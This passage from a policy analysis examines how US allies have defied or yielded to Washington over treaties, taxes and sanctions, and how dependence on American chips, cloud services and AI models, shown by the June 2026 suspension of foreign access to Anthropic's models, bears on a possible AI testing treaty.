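| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The dates of notice come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). MAG, a mine-clearing charity, marked the Baltic states' departure on the day it happened. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) reported Finland's departure, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database records Poland's.

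The treaty's exit rule gave these governments a reason to hurry. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine was a member when Russia invaded, so it cannot leave until the war is over. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) argues that the five neighbours left while they could still do so lawfully.

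The countries leaving the treaty have faced few consequences so far. At their meeting in December 2025 the remaining members expressed "regret", and New Zealand complained on behalf of several Latin American states that this was too weak, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Canada, which sponsored the treaty and leads NATO's force in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, and Finland intends to acquire a million of them, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026).

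Washington does not seem to have asked the five states to withdraw. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a looser American policy on mines in December 2025, months after all five had given notice. Finland is the clearest example. It refused the treaty in 1997, joined in 2012 and gave notice in 2025, while the United States remained outside throughout. Over that period, Finland's view of the danger from Russia changed much more than the American position on membership did.

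American behaviour may still have mattered indirectly. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, attributes Finland's decision to leave the treaty above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine, but it also lists political shifts in the United States. A government that fears its ally will abandon it has more reason to want weapons it can use alone.

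The withdrawals have also made joint operations a problem within Europe. FOI expects particular difficulty between Sweden and Finland, because they cooperate very closely on defence and Sweden interprets the treaty strictly. Swedish officers may soon have to ask the same questions about Finnish minefields that Canadian officers once asked about American ones.

An AI treaty that limited military uses, or capped the capability of models that armed forces wanted, would face the same danger. If allied governments came to believe that Russia or China was gaining an advantage from AI, they might leave the treaty without prompting from Washington, and perhaps even if Washington had joined.

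## What Washington does to allies that defy it

The United States did not object when its allies joined the landmine treaty, so that case does not show how it responds when it does object. Where it has objected strongly, it suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986 over visits by warships, but did almost nothing to allies that joined the International Criminal Court. Since 2025 Washington has relied mainly on tariffs and financial sanctions, which it can threaten over nearly any subject, including technology rules.

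### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, barred ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. In February 1985 it refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because the US Navy, as a matter of policy, would not say whether the ship was carrying nuclear weapons. After another eighteen months of argument, Washington announced that it was "suspending its security obligations to New Zealand" until New Zealand took corrective measures, according to an August 1986 news-agency report, NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie*.

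Those obligations came from ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Each party had promised to meet an armed attack on another in line with its own constitutional processes, so New Zealand lost a promise worded much like the ones Japan and South Korea have. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, argued that access to ports was New Zealand's main contribution to the alliance. He also worried about imitators, saying that New Zealand's conduct would encourage "those who hope to tear at the fabric of Western cooperation".

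Australia tried to avoid taking sides but eventually backed Washington, while keeping its defence ties with both the United States and New Zealand. New Zealand therefore faced the penalty alone. Washington kept the penalty narrow, imposing no trade sanctions, and Shultz said that the two countries would "part as friends, but we part on security matters". Other relations recovered, but defence cooperation remained limited into the 1990s, even after the US Navy stopped carrying nuclear weapons on its surface ships.

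The ban directly obstructed the alliance's military work, which is what selective defiance predicts an ally will be punished for. American warships could not use New Zealand's ports without giving up a policy they followed everywhere. A treaty limiting AI capabilities would probably obstruct that work too, but a testing treaty that exempted armed forces would not.

Washington also took unusually little risk in withdrawing its promise to defend New Zealand, because no country was threatening to attack it. New Zealanders lost little for the same reason. Washington would have to think much harder before doing the same to South Korea, but ministers in Seoul would also have far more to fear if it did. The New Zealand case shows that the United States will suspend a defence commitment over a policy dispute, but not how readily it would do so where war is a real possibility.

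### The criminal court and its exemptions

The International Criminal Court is a better comparison for an AI treaty because joining it meant ratifying a text that Washington had rejected. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998 by 120 votes to 7. The United States voted against it because the court could try American soldiers, and Russia, China and India also opposed the court. Simmons (2009) pointed out in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half the world's states still joined within eight years of the first ratification.

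In August 2002 Congress passed the *American Servicemembers' Protection Act* to punish governments that had joined the International Criminal Court. From July 2003 the law barred American military aid to them, but the president could waive the ban where the national interest required it or where a government had agreed not to hand Americans over to the court.

The ban exempted NATO members, Taiwan and "major non-NATO allies", a legal category in which Congress expressly included Japan, South Korea and Australia. Congress also included New Zealand, although Washington had stopped promising to defend it sixteen years earlier. South Korea ratified the Rome Statute that November, three months after Congress exempted it, and Japan joined in 2007.

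The court was therefore a less severe test of South Korea and Japan than it first appears. They defied Washington on a matter it cared about a great deal, but when they joined, the law already exempted them from its main penalty. Canada, France, Germany and Britain had ratified before Congress passed the law, so its exemptions can hardly explain their decisions. The aid ban would not have hurt most of these allies much, since countries as rich as Japan and Canada buy their own weapons. It mattered more to poorer states, and in July 2003 the Bush administration suspended aid to about 35 governments, including several that NATO had just invited to join.

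Other parts of the law did apply to allies. The president may use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free an American held by the court, which sits in The Hague, in the Netherlands, a NATO ally. Congress also ordered safeguards to keep classified information from reaching the court through its member states. No president has used force under the law, and Congress repealed the aid ban in 2008.

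### Who refused to promise immunity

Washington also asked governments, both members and non-members of the court, to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to it. By 2005 Washington had announced about 100 agreements. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the countries then in the European Union did not sign. Romania, which wanted to join NATO, signed in August 2002.

In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, the political scientist Judith Kelley (2007) used this campaign to study what governments do when a powerful state asks them to go against a treaty they have joined. She compared the states that signed with those that refused. American power and the threat of losing military aid explained only some of the signatures. Many of the governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court, and those of countries with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they ought to keep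 the commitment they had made.

Kelley concludes that treaties constrain the states that join them, as well as revealing which states were already willing to behave in a certain way. If that is right, an ally such as Canada or Germany would be hardest to move after ratifying an AI treaty, so Washington would do best to apply pressure earlier. The history of the nuclear ban fits this. American requests to allies before the negotiations coincided with a nearly united vote against, whereas the 2020 letters asking members to withdraw seem to have had no effect.

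Governments' public explanations are weak evidence of their motives, however. The EU adopted conclusions on these agreements in September 2002, and a minister who refused an American request because of that common position would probably have talked about principle as well. The exempt allies also had no aid to lose. The best evidence of motive comes from governments that lost American aid and still refused to sign.

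### Sanctions on the court and its staff

The second Trump administration has gone much further against the court, but still has not penalised member states for belonging to it. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on court officials, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. That August the administration sanctioned judges from Canada and France, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*. A year later it sanctioned the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane. Russia was the only other country to have done so, as Shelton (2026) noted in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*.

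On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, freezing any assets it has under American control and restricting its dealings with Americans. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) listed four licences that limit the effect. One lets the court continue its essential operations for 180 days, until early April 2027, and the others cover its information technology, pensions and detainees. The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's members time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Washington is thus using the threat to the court's survival to put pressure on its member governments.

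The foreign ministers of Canada, Japan, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands replied the same day that they "regret and strongly disagree with" the sanctions (Government of the Netherlands, *Joint Statement on Support for the International Criminal Court (ICC)*, 2026). The three judges from allied states mentioned above all come from countries that signed. South Korea belongs to the court but did not sign, though that may mean little, since Spain and Belgium are also members and did not sign.

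Three weeks later, at a summit in Montréal, Canada and the European Union (2026) declared that they "deeply regret" the sanctions and reaffirmed their support for the court. They promised further "constructive and inclusive dialogue" with states outside the court, and announced no countermeasures at the summit. Edelson (2026) reports in *‘History will judge’* that European governments were also considering ways to shield the court. If they do so before the licence expires, they will be accepting some harm to themselves to protect a treaty body, which is stronger defiance than a statement.

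If a treaty creates an international body, Washington can punish that body instead of an ally. An AI inspectorate would need banks, software and staff who can travel, and the United States could put pressure on all of these without changing a defence treaty or a tariff. It could also sanction individual evaluators, as it has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court. If each member's own agency did the testing instead, Washington would have to sanction part of an allied government, which it has not done to any ally over the court.

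### The vote on shipping emissions

The recent case most like an AI treaty concerns the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. In April 2025 its members voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework. The framework would limit greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Formal adoption, which would make the rules binding, was due that October.

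In August, Washington rejected the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) draft net-zero deal for shipping as a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organisation", according to Global Trade Review's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*. It also threatened sanctions on countries that approved the deal, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that the threats of tariffs and sanctions fell especially on developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change.

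On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning talks on the Net-Zero Framework for shipping for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond linked the loss of support to American threats of retaliation in *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Most EU members voted to continue, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*, but Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, abstained. DNV reported in *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* that the delay also held up an unrelated plan to cut air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic.

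If four countries had switched from delay to continuing, the vote would have been tied at 53 each. Since so few votes could change the result, it is plausible that the threats were decisive. But oil exporters had their own reasons to vote for delay. The April and October figures are also not directly comparable, because the April vote was on the text and the October vote was on procedure. A government could vote for delay and still support the framework.

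In early September 2026 the framework survived another round of talks largely intact, despite a push by the United States and oil states to weaken it (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But the IMO's environment committee ended its next meeting on 4 December without a vote on adoption, and members instead agreed on an outline for a new text to replace it. Under that outline, the rules would start in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

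The outline is weaker than the framework. It replaces two sets of emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It also includes a proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others to let shipping companies that miss their targets invest in green projects instead of paying into a common fund. Those investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

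Most countries still supported the framework's main design, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision would have damaged unity and complicated later work on guidelines and certification (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Talks on the new text will resume in April. The supporters have lost two years, and Tonga has warned that another deadlock could follow.

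Like an AI testing treaty, the Net-Zero Framework would regulate companies, leave defence alone and apply in practice to American business. Washington still treated it as a serious threat and promised to retaliate against anyone who supported it. But the allies were trying to pass it through an organisation that includes the United States and where officials prefer agreement to close votes. Allies that wrote their own AI treaty would not need American or Saudi consent to adopt it.

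### Digital taxes and the UK technology deal

Digital services taxes are the closest in subject to an AI treaty, because they fall mainly on large American technology companies. Britain's is a 2% tax on the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services, including more than £25 million from British users. Washington regards the tax as discrimination against American firms, although the law does not mention nationality.

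At the end of June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Two days later, a day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would scrap the tax. The talks restarted, but the concession did not stop Trump from breaking them off again in October, this time over a television advertisement in which the province of Ontario criticised tariffs.

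Britain has so far kept the digital tax it introduced in 2020 despite tariff threats from the first Trump administration. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) traces what has happened since. In February 2025 Trump issued a memorandum promising investigations and tariffs in response to taxes and regulations that discriminate against American firms. Washington has more recently threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. By August 2026 Andy Burnham's new government was willing to "discuss" the British tax, but reportedly planned to replace it only once a global solution existed.

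The technology deal that Britain and the United States agreed in September 2025 has stalled. It was an informal memorandum on AI research, data centres, quantum technology and nuclear energy, and American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Within months it ran into trouble over British digital taxes and rules on American farm products and online safety. Negotiators resumed talks in early 2026, but the disputes over the tax and online safety rules remain unresolved, and companies have abandoned some of the investment. Britain has missed out on benefits it wanted, though none that it was legally owed.

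Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may cause more trouble than the tax, and they are much closer to what a testing treaty would require. A British law obliging American developers to let evaluators examine a model before release would fall within the February 2025 memorandum if Washington judged it discriminatory. Ratifying a treaty would not prevent that, but it might help politically if many countries adopted the same rule at once and each could say it was keeping a shared promise.

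### When joining together protects each ally

How much protection allies get from joining a treaty as a group depends on whether the American penalty on each ally shrinks as more join. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each ally gains 2 from joining. In the first case, Washington can impose penalties worth 12 in total and divides them equally among the joiners. In the second, it can impose a penalty of 3 on every joiner, however many there are.

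| Allies that join | Result for each if they share a penalty of 12 | Result for each if every joiner pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 12 = −10 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 − 1.7 = +0.3 | −1 |
| 21 | 2 − 0.6 = +1.4 | −1 |

In the first version, allies gain from joining only if more than six join. If they all doubt that enough others will join, they all stay out of a treaty that would have benefited them. They can solve this problem by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only once seven have ratified it, provided that Washington punishes no one before then. In the second version, each joiner loses 1 however many join, so nobody joins.

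Washington could rank its allies publicly and threaten to direct the whole 12 at the highest-ranked one that joins, instead of dividing its penalties equally. The top ally would stay out, because joining would leave it 10 worse off. The second ally would then be the highest-ranked if it joined, so it would stay out too, and so on down the list. If every ally believes the threat, none joins and Washington never has to impose a penalty. The allies could defeat this strategy by promising to share the losses from any penalty on a member. The EU can do this to some extent because its members have a common trade policy and can retaliate together.

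Some penalties would hurt the United States more than others. American importers and consumers bear part of the cost of a tariff, so tariffs on twenty allies would hurt the United States much more than tariffs on one. Visa bans and sanctions on officials do the United States little harm per country. Cutting off chips or AI models falls somewhere between, since American companies would lose the sales.

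The shipping vote looks more like the list than like either version, with Washington directing its threats at the governments least able to bear them while most of the EU held firm. If every government had expected the same heavy penalty and the same modest gain, none would have voted to continue, yet 49 did. And the 63 countries that approved the framework in April should have felt safe enough to keep supporting it in October if numbers alone gave protection.

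Differences in what each country stood to gain may explain the result equally well. Small islands threatened by rising seas would have had a strong reason to defy Washington, while oil exporters would have had none. Voting to continue talks also commits a country to much less than ratifying a treaty, so some of the 49 might have given way later. For an AI treaty, the vote suggests that a large group would protect its members, though unevenly, and that Washington would first look for members it could pull away. Canada is an obvious candidate because it retreated quickly over its digital tax.

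### Penalties that never have to be imposed

Counting only the penalties that allies have suffered makes defiance look safer than it is, because that count misses threats that worked. Canada dropped its digital services tax before the first payment was due, and Sweden, which reportedly received an American warning, never signed the nuclear ban treaty.

Suppose Washington objects to something in 20 disputes, allies give way in 15, and Washington punishes one of the five that defy it. It has then punished allies in 5% of all the disputes, but in 20% of those where they defied it. The risk for the 15 that gave way could be higher still, since governments are most likely to give way when they expect to be hit hard. They are more likely to defy Washington when they expect little punishment, as when South Korea ratified the Rome Statute after Congress had exempted it from the aid ban.

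There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because angry speeches and tariff threats get reported, while an American official's quiet assurance that an ally may go ahead usually does not. Japan's consultation with Washington before signing the landmine treaty drew far less notice than a public quarrel would have. Some of the loudest threats also come to nothing, as those over Britain's digital tax have so far, after six years.

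A change in an ally's position soon after a private or public American request is more useful evidence, especially if the ally had already committed itself. In October 2026 DW quoted an observer who said the United States had been pressing other governments to change their positions, and in some cases their votes, on the criminal court. If Washington privately talked an ally out of an AI treaty in the same way, outsiders would see neither a signature nor a penalty, and the ally might well say it thought the treaty was premature.

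## Dependence on American chips, cloud services and models

Besides tariffs and sanctions, Washington can use AI to pressure allies, because their governments and companies rely heavily on American chips, cloud services and models. The shutdown of two American models in June 2026 is the best evidence so far of how a cut-off works and how allies respond to one.

### Weaponized interdependence

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how trade and financial links that benefit everyone can give one state power over the rest. Networks for payments, data and components tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.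 It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that can make the companies running the hub obey.

One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between the world's banks. When Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Britain, France and Germany stayed in it and wanted trade with Iran to continue. Threatened with American sanctions, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks that November. The three governments set up a separate trade channel, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

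Britain, France and Germany stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after Washington withdrew, but European companies stopped trading with Iran because they needed American banks and customers more. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if Ottawa or Berlin ratified it but the companies it was meant to regulate followed Washington's orders instead.

### What Washington can withhold

The allies' share of the world's AI computing power is small. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China 15%, which left about a tenth for everyone else. The data covered only part of the world's total, so the shares are rough. The allies' share also overstates their independence, since American companies own some of the data centres in allied countries.

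Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of the European cloud market in mid-2025, and European providers held 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. Japan initially chose only American companies for its shared government cloud, then conditionally added a domestic one, Sakura Internet, in 2023. The gap is similar in AI models, with the United States producing 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings.

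The US government has a different tool for each of these products:

| Product | Washington's main tool | How soon a cut-off would hurt | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences | Over months or years, since installed chips keep working | Weaker domestic chips, or Chinese ones |
| Cloud services | Sanctions that forbid American companies to serve a customer | Within days | Domestic providers, after a costly move |
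| Models | Export controls on access | Within hours | Older American models, domestic models or Chinese open models |

The Commerce Department can require a licence to export advanced American chips, and can refuse to grant one. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany, buy chips fairly freely, while capping sales to most other countries. The capped countries included Poland and Portugal, although both are in NATO. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, but its publication showed that Washington was willing to treat some treaty allies worse than others.

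If Washington refused an ally chip licences, that ally's share of the world's AI computing power would shrink each year. Suppose the ally has 1% of the total and the total doubles every year. If it can buy no new chips, its share falls to 0.5% after one year and 0.25% after two. Projects meant to reduce dependence on American technology would suffer too. According to Brookings, Noetra, a Japanese effort to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. France's Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

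**Cloud services.** American cloud companies must obey US sanctions wherever their customers are. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Washington sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. It had already promised European governments that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its services in Europe. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this promise as an attempt to reassure Brussels after Trump's tariffs of April 2025. The promise offers some protection, but a lawsuit might take months and Microsoft could lose.

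The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities with a warrant make an American cloud provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The law applies to criminal investigations, not general spying, and providers can challenge some orders. Still, an allied agency that tested AI models under a treaty would have a good reason to keep its records off servers run by American companies.

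Until June 2026, most governments assumed that access to a commercial AI model was a matter between the developer and its customers. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* attributes this assumption to decades in which American software, cloud services and chips spread so widely that access to them seemed permanent.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic let only vetted organisations use it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply,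 so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's stated concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Other explanations soon circulated. The news site Semafor reported a fear that a group linked to China had gained access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If that is right, Washington objected partly to an ally's company having the model at all.

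Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to military supply chains. So the order may have had as much to do with Anthropic as with foreigners.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software, as long as the supplier did not transfer the technology or source code. A bill before Congress would explicitly give the department this power, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted the department already had it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered all foreigners regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn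 the order.

Ordinary users lost Fable after three days. The more serious loss was Mythos, which allied organisations had only just received through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. Herald Business reported that Anthropic had added about 150 institutions in 15 countries on 2 June, including Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency. NATO also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Reports conflict over whether the EU's cybersecurity agency was already using Mythos or still negotiating for access.

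Anthropic restored the models in stages. On 26 June the department let it restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026), while allied organisations had to wait. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic accepted security conditions, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government on extending Mythos to partners abroad (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

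The partial return on 26 June is more worrying for allies than the original order. On 12 June Washington could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, so it was under pressure to settle the matter quickly. By 26 June it had a list of approved American users. If developers build reliable checks on nationality, a future order could exclude one country and leave everyone else connected.

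### How allied governments reacted

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied the White House for days for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries. Despite its close alliance with the United States and years of cooperation on testing AI, Britain regained access to the models no earlier than other foreign countries.

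Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but he called it a mistake not to diversify. According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and it opened talks with the White House. France's official advisory council on AI called the order a "kill switch" that was no longer hypothetical.

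Japan reacted more calmly. It had arranged its access to Mythos through the US Treasury, and the minister responsible for financial services said on 16 June that a pause was "not necessarily a major issue", according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). The minister was more concerned that Anthropic had released the two models worldwide, even for three days. So the Japanese government partly shared the US government's worry, and it had learned to treat access as something governments negotiate.

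The G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. There was talk of a "trusted partners" scheme under which selected countries would get the best models, but RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the order itself. No ally retaliated. Experts in Europe disagreed about what to do next, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

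These reactions are weak evidence of how allies would behave over a treaty, because Washington had not asked them for anything, so they could not have ended the cut-off by making a concession. But the cut-off did not frighten allied leaders away from supporting international rules, since Carney was among those who signed the call for mandatory testing three months later.

### Licences for foreign testers

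A testing treaty would need evaluators outside the United States to examine American models before release. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, an evaluator in Ottawa would need a US licence to test an unreleased American model. Washington could obstruct the treaty by refusing these licences, without threatening allies or imposing tariffs.

Something close to this happened in June. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order then covered foreign safety institutes along with everyone else. Chatham House argued that shutting them out weakened the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a crisis.

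The government has since built its own system for reviewing models. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licences. But OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and criticises the administration for keeping the detailed framework secret after finishing it in August.

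Allies therefore don't know what the framework says about them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that complied with a testing treaty might break its understanding with Washington. If it doesn't, companies could voluntarily give allied testers access, as Anthropic did with Britain, and a treaty might need little from Washington except that it not object.

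### What allies can withhold

American AI companies also depend on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to run at full speed, and SK Hynix and Samsung produced roughly four-fifths of the world's supply in mid-2025, according to the market researcher Counterpoint. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings used in advanced chipmaking, along with important equipment.

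Using this leverage against Washington would be difficult. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so to restrict American developers the Netherlands would have to stop selling chipmaking machines to Taiwan too, or persuade Taiwan to stop supplying the Americans. Existing machines would keep running for a while without new deliveries, although they need spare parts and servicing. A South Korean ban on memory exports would hurt American companies sooner, perhaps within months, but South Korea would lose some of its most valuable exports, and customers to Micron, the American company that makes most of the memory South Korea doesn't.

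Japan put similar pressure on South Korea, another US ally, in July 2019. During a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korean companies bought mainly from Japanese suppliers. The South Korean factories kept running. Their owners found other suppliers, Seoul funded domestic production, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Chokepoints, including American models, are most useful as threats, because customers start to replace a supplier once it cuts them off.

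Writers who want allies to use their position disagree about how. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), wants South Korea to use its strength in chipmaking to become a trusted partner with assured access. Forethought suggests that middle powers eventually demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could respond if Washington withdrew access to AI. It also sees widespread use of American AI as leverage, because developers would lose more by cutting off a large customer. That is true of the developers, but they did not make the decision to ban foreign access in June.

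### How the Dutch and Japanese aligned in 2023

Allies agreed when Washington last asked them to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the United States limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese companies sold competing equipment, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt similar rules, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in September it began to require licences for some of the company's less advanced ones.

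Washington could have acted without its allies. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made equipment that contains or depends on American technology, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some older Dutch machines. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later, but the restriction remained.

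In December 2024 Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment because they had their own controls, but applied the rule to equipment made in South Korea. It also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, most of which South Korean companies made. Japan and the Netherlands thus kept more control over their own exports than South Korea, which had not adopted matching rules.

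The case has the same ambiguity as the nuclear ban. The Dutch and Japanese governments also worried about China's armed forces, so they may have been partly willing. They were joining the United States against a rival, whereas an AI treaty that Washington opposed would require them to resist American pressure. Even so, the case weakens the idea that lithography machines protect the Netherlands from that pressure, because ASML's importance is the reason Washington has pressed the Dutch government so hard.

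### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, extends this cooperation to many more countries. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the EU and Kazakhstan, which has also joined China's rival AI organisation. According to Brookings, the initiative can give members real protection against Chinese pressure on minerals and chips.

It would also make it harder for members to turn their supplies against the United States. The draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August describes signing as a commitment, not a "membership subscription". The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the American statement on AI opportunity, a wider group than Pax Silica's members.

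The EU joined during the few weeks when Washington had switched off the two models and Brussels was asking for them back. The EU had probably made most of the decision earlier, and the two matters concern different parts of the supply chain. But the cut-off evidently did not anger European governments enough to make them reconsider.

### How a cut-off differs from a weaker defence promise

The June order took effect within hours, and Washington reversed it in under three weeks. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers could use the next-best model instead. Doubt about a defence promise is much harder to reverse, because allies and adversaries would remember it.

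Allies' dependence on American AI and their dependence on American protection overlap in cybersecurity. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access to Mythos had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and that NATO itself was among the organisations affected. If an ally defends its power grid or banks with American models, a US penalty that restricted its access to AI could also weaken its security.

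A cut-off hurts American companies too. The order interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Apple and Google opposed the order in an open letter, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. War on the Rocks argued that every unpredictable pause also makes Chinese models more attractive. Many of these models are open, so users can download and run them without permission from Washington or Beijing. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen.

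Treaty allies would find switching to Chinese models harder than Singapore did. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy in early 2025 and South Korea suspended new downloads, although running an open model on domestic servers avoids most of the privacy problem. Brookings expects regulators and security services to reject Chinese systems in critical infrastructure whatever they cost. A Chinese open model might be good enough for an office in Osaka, but probably not for a hospital network or an army.

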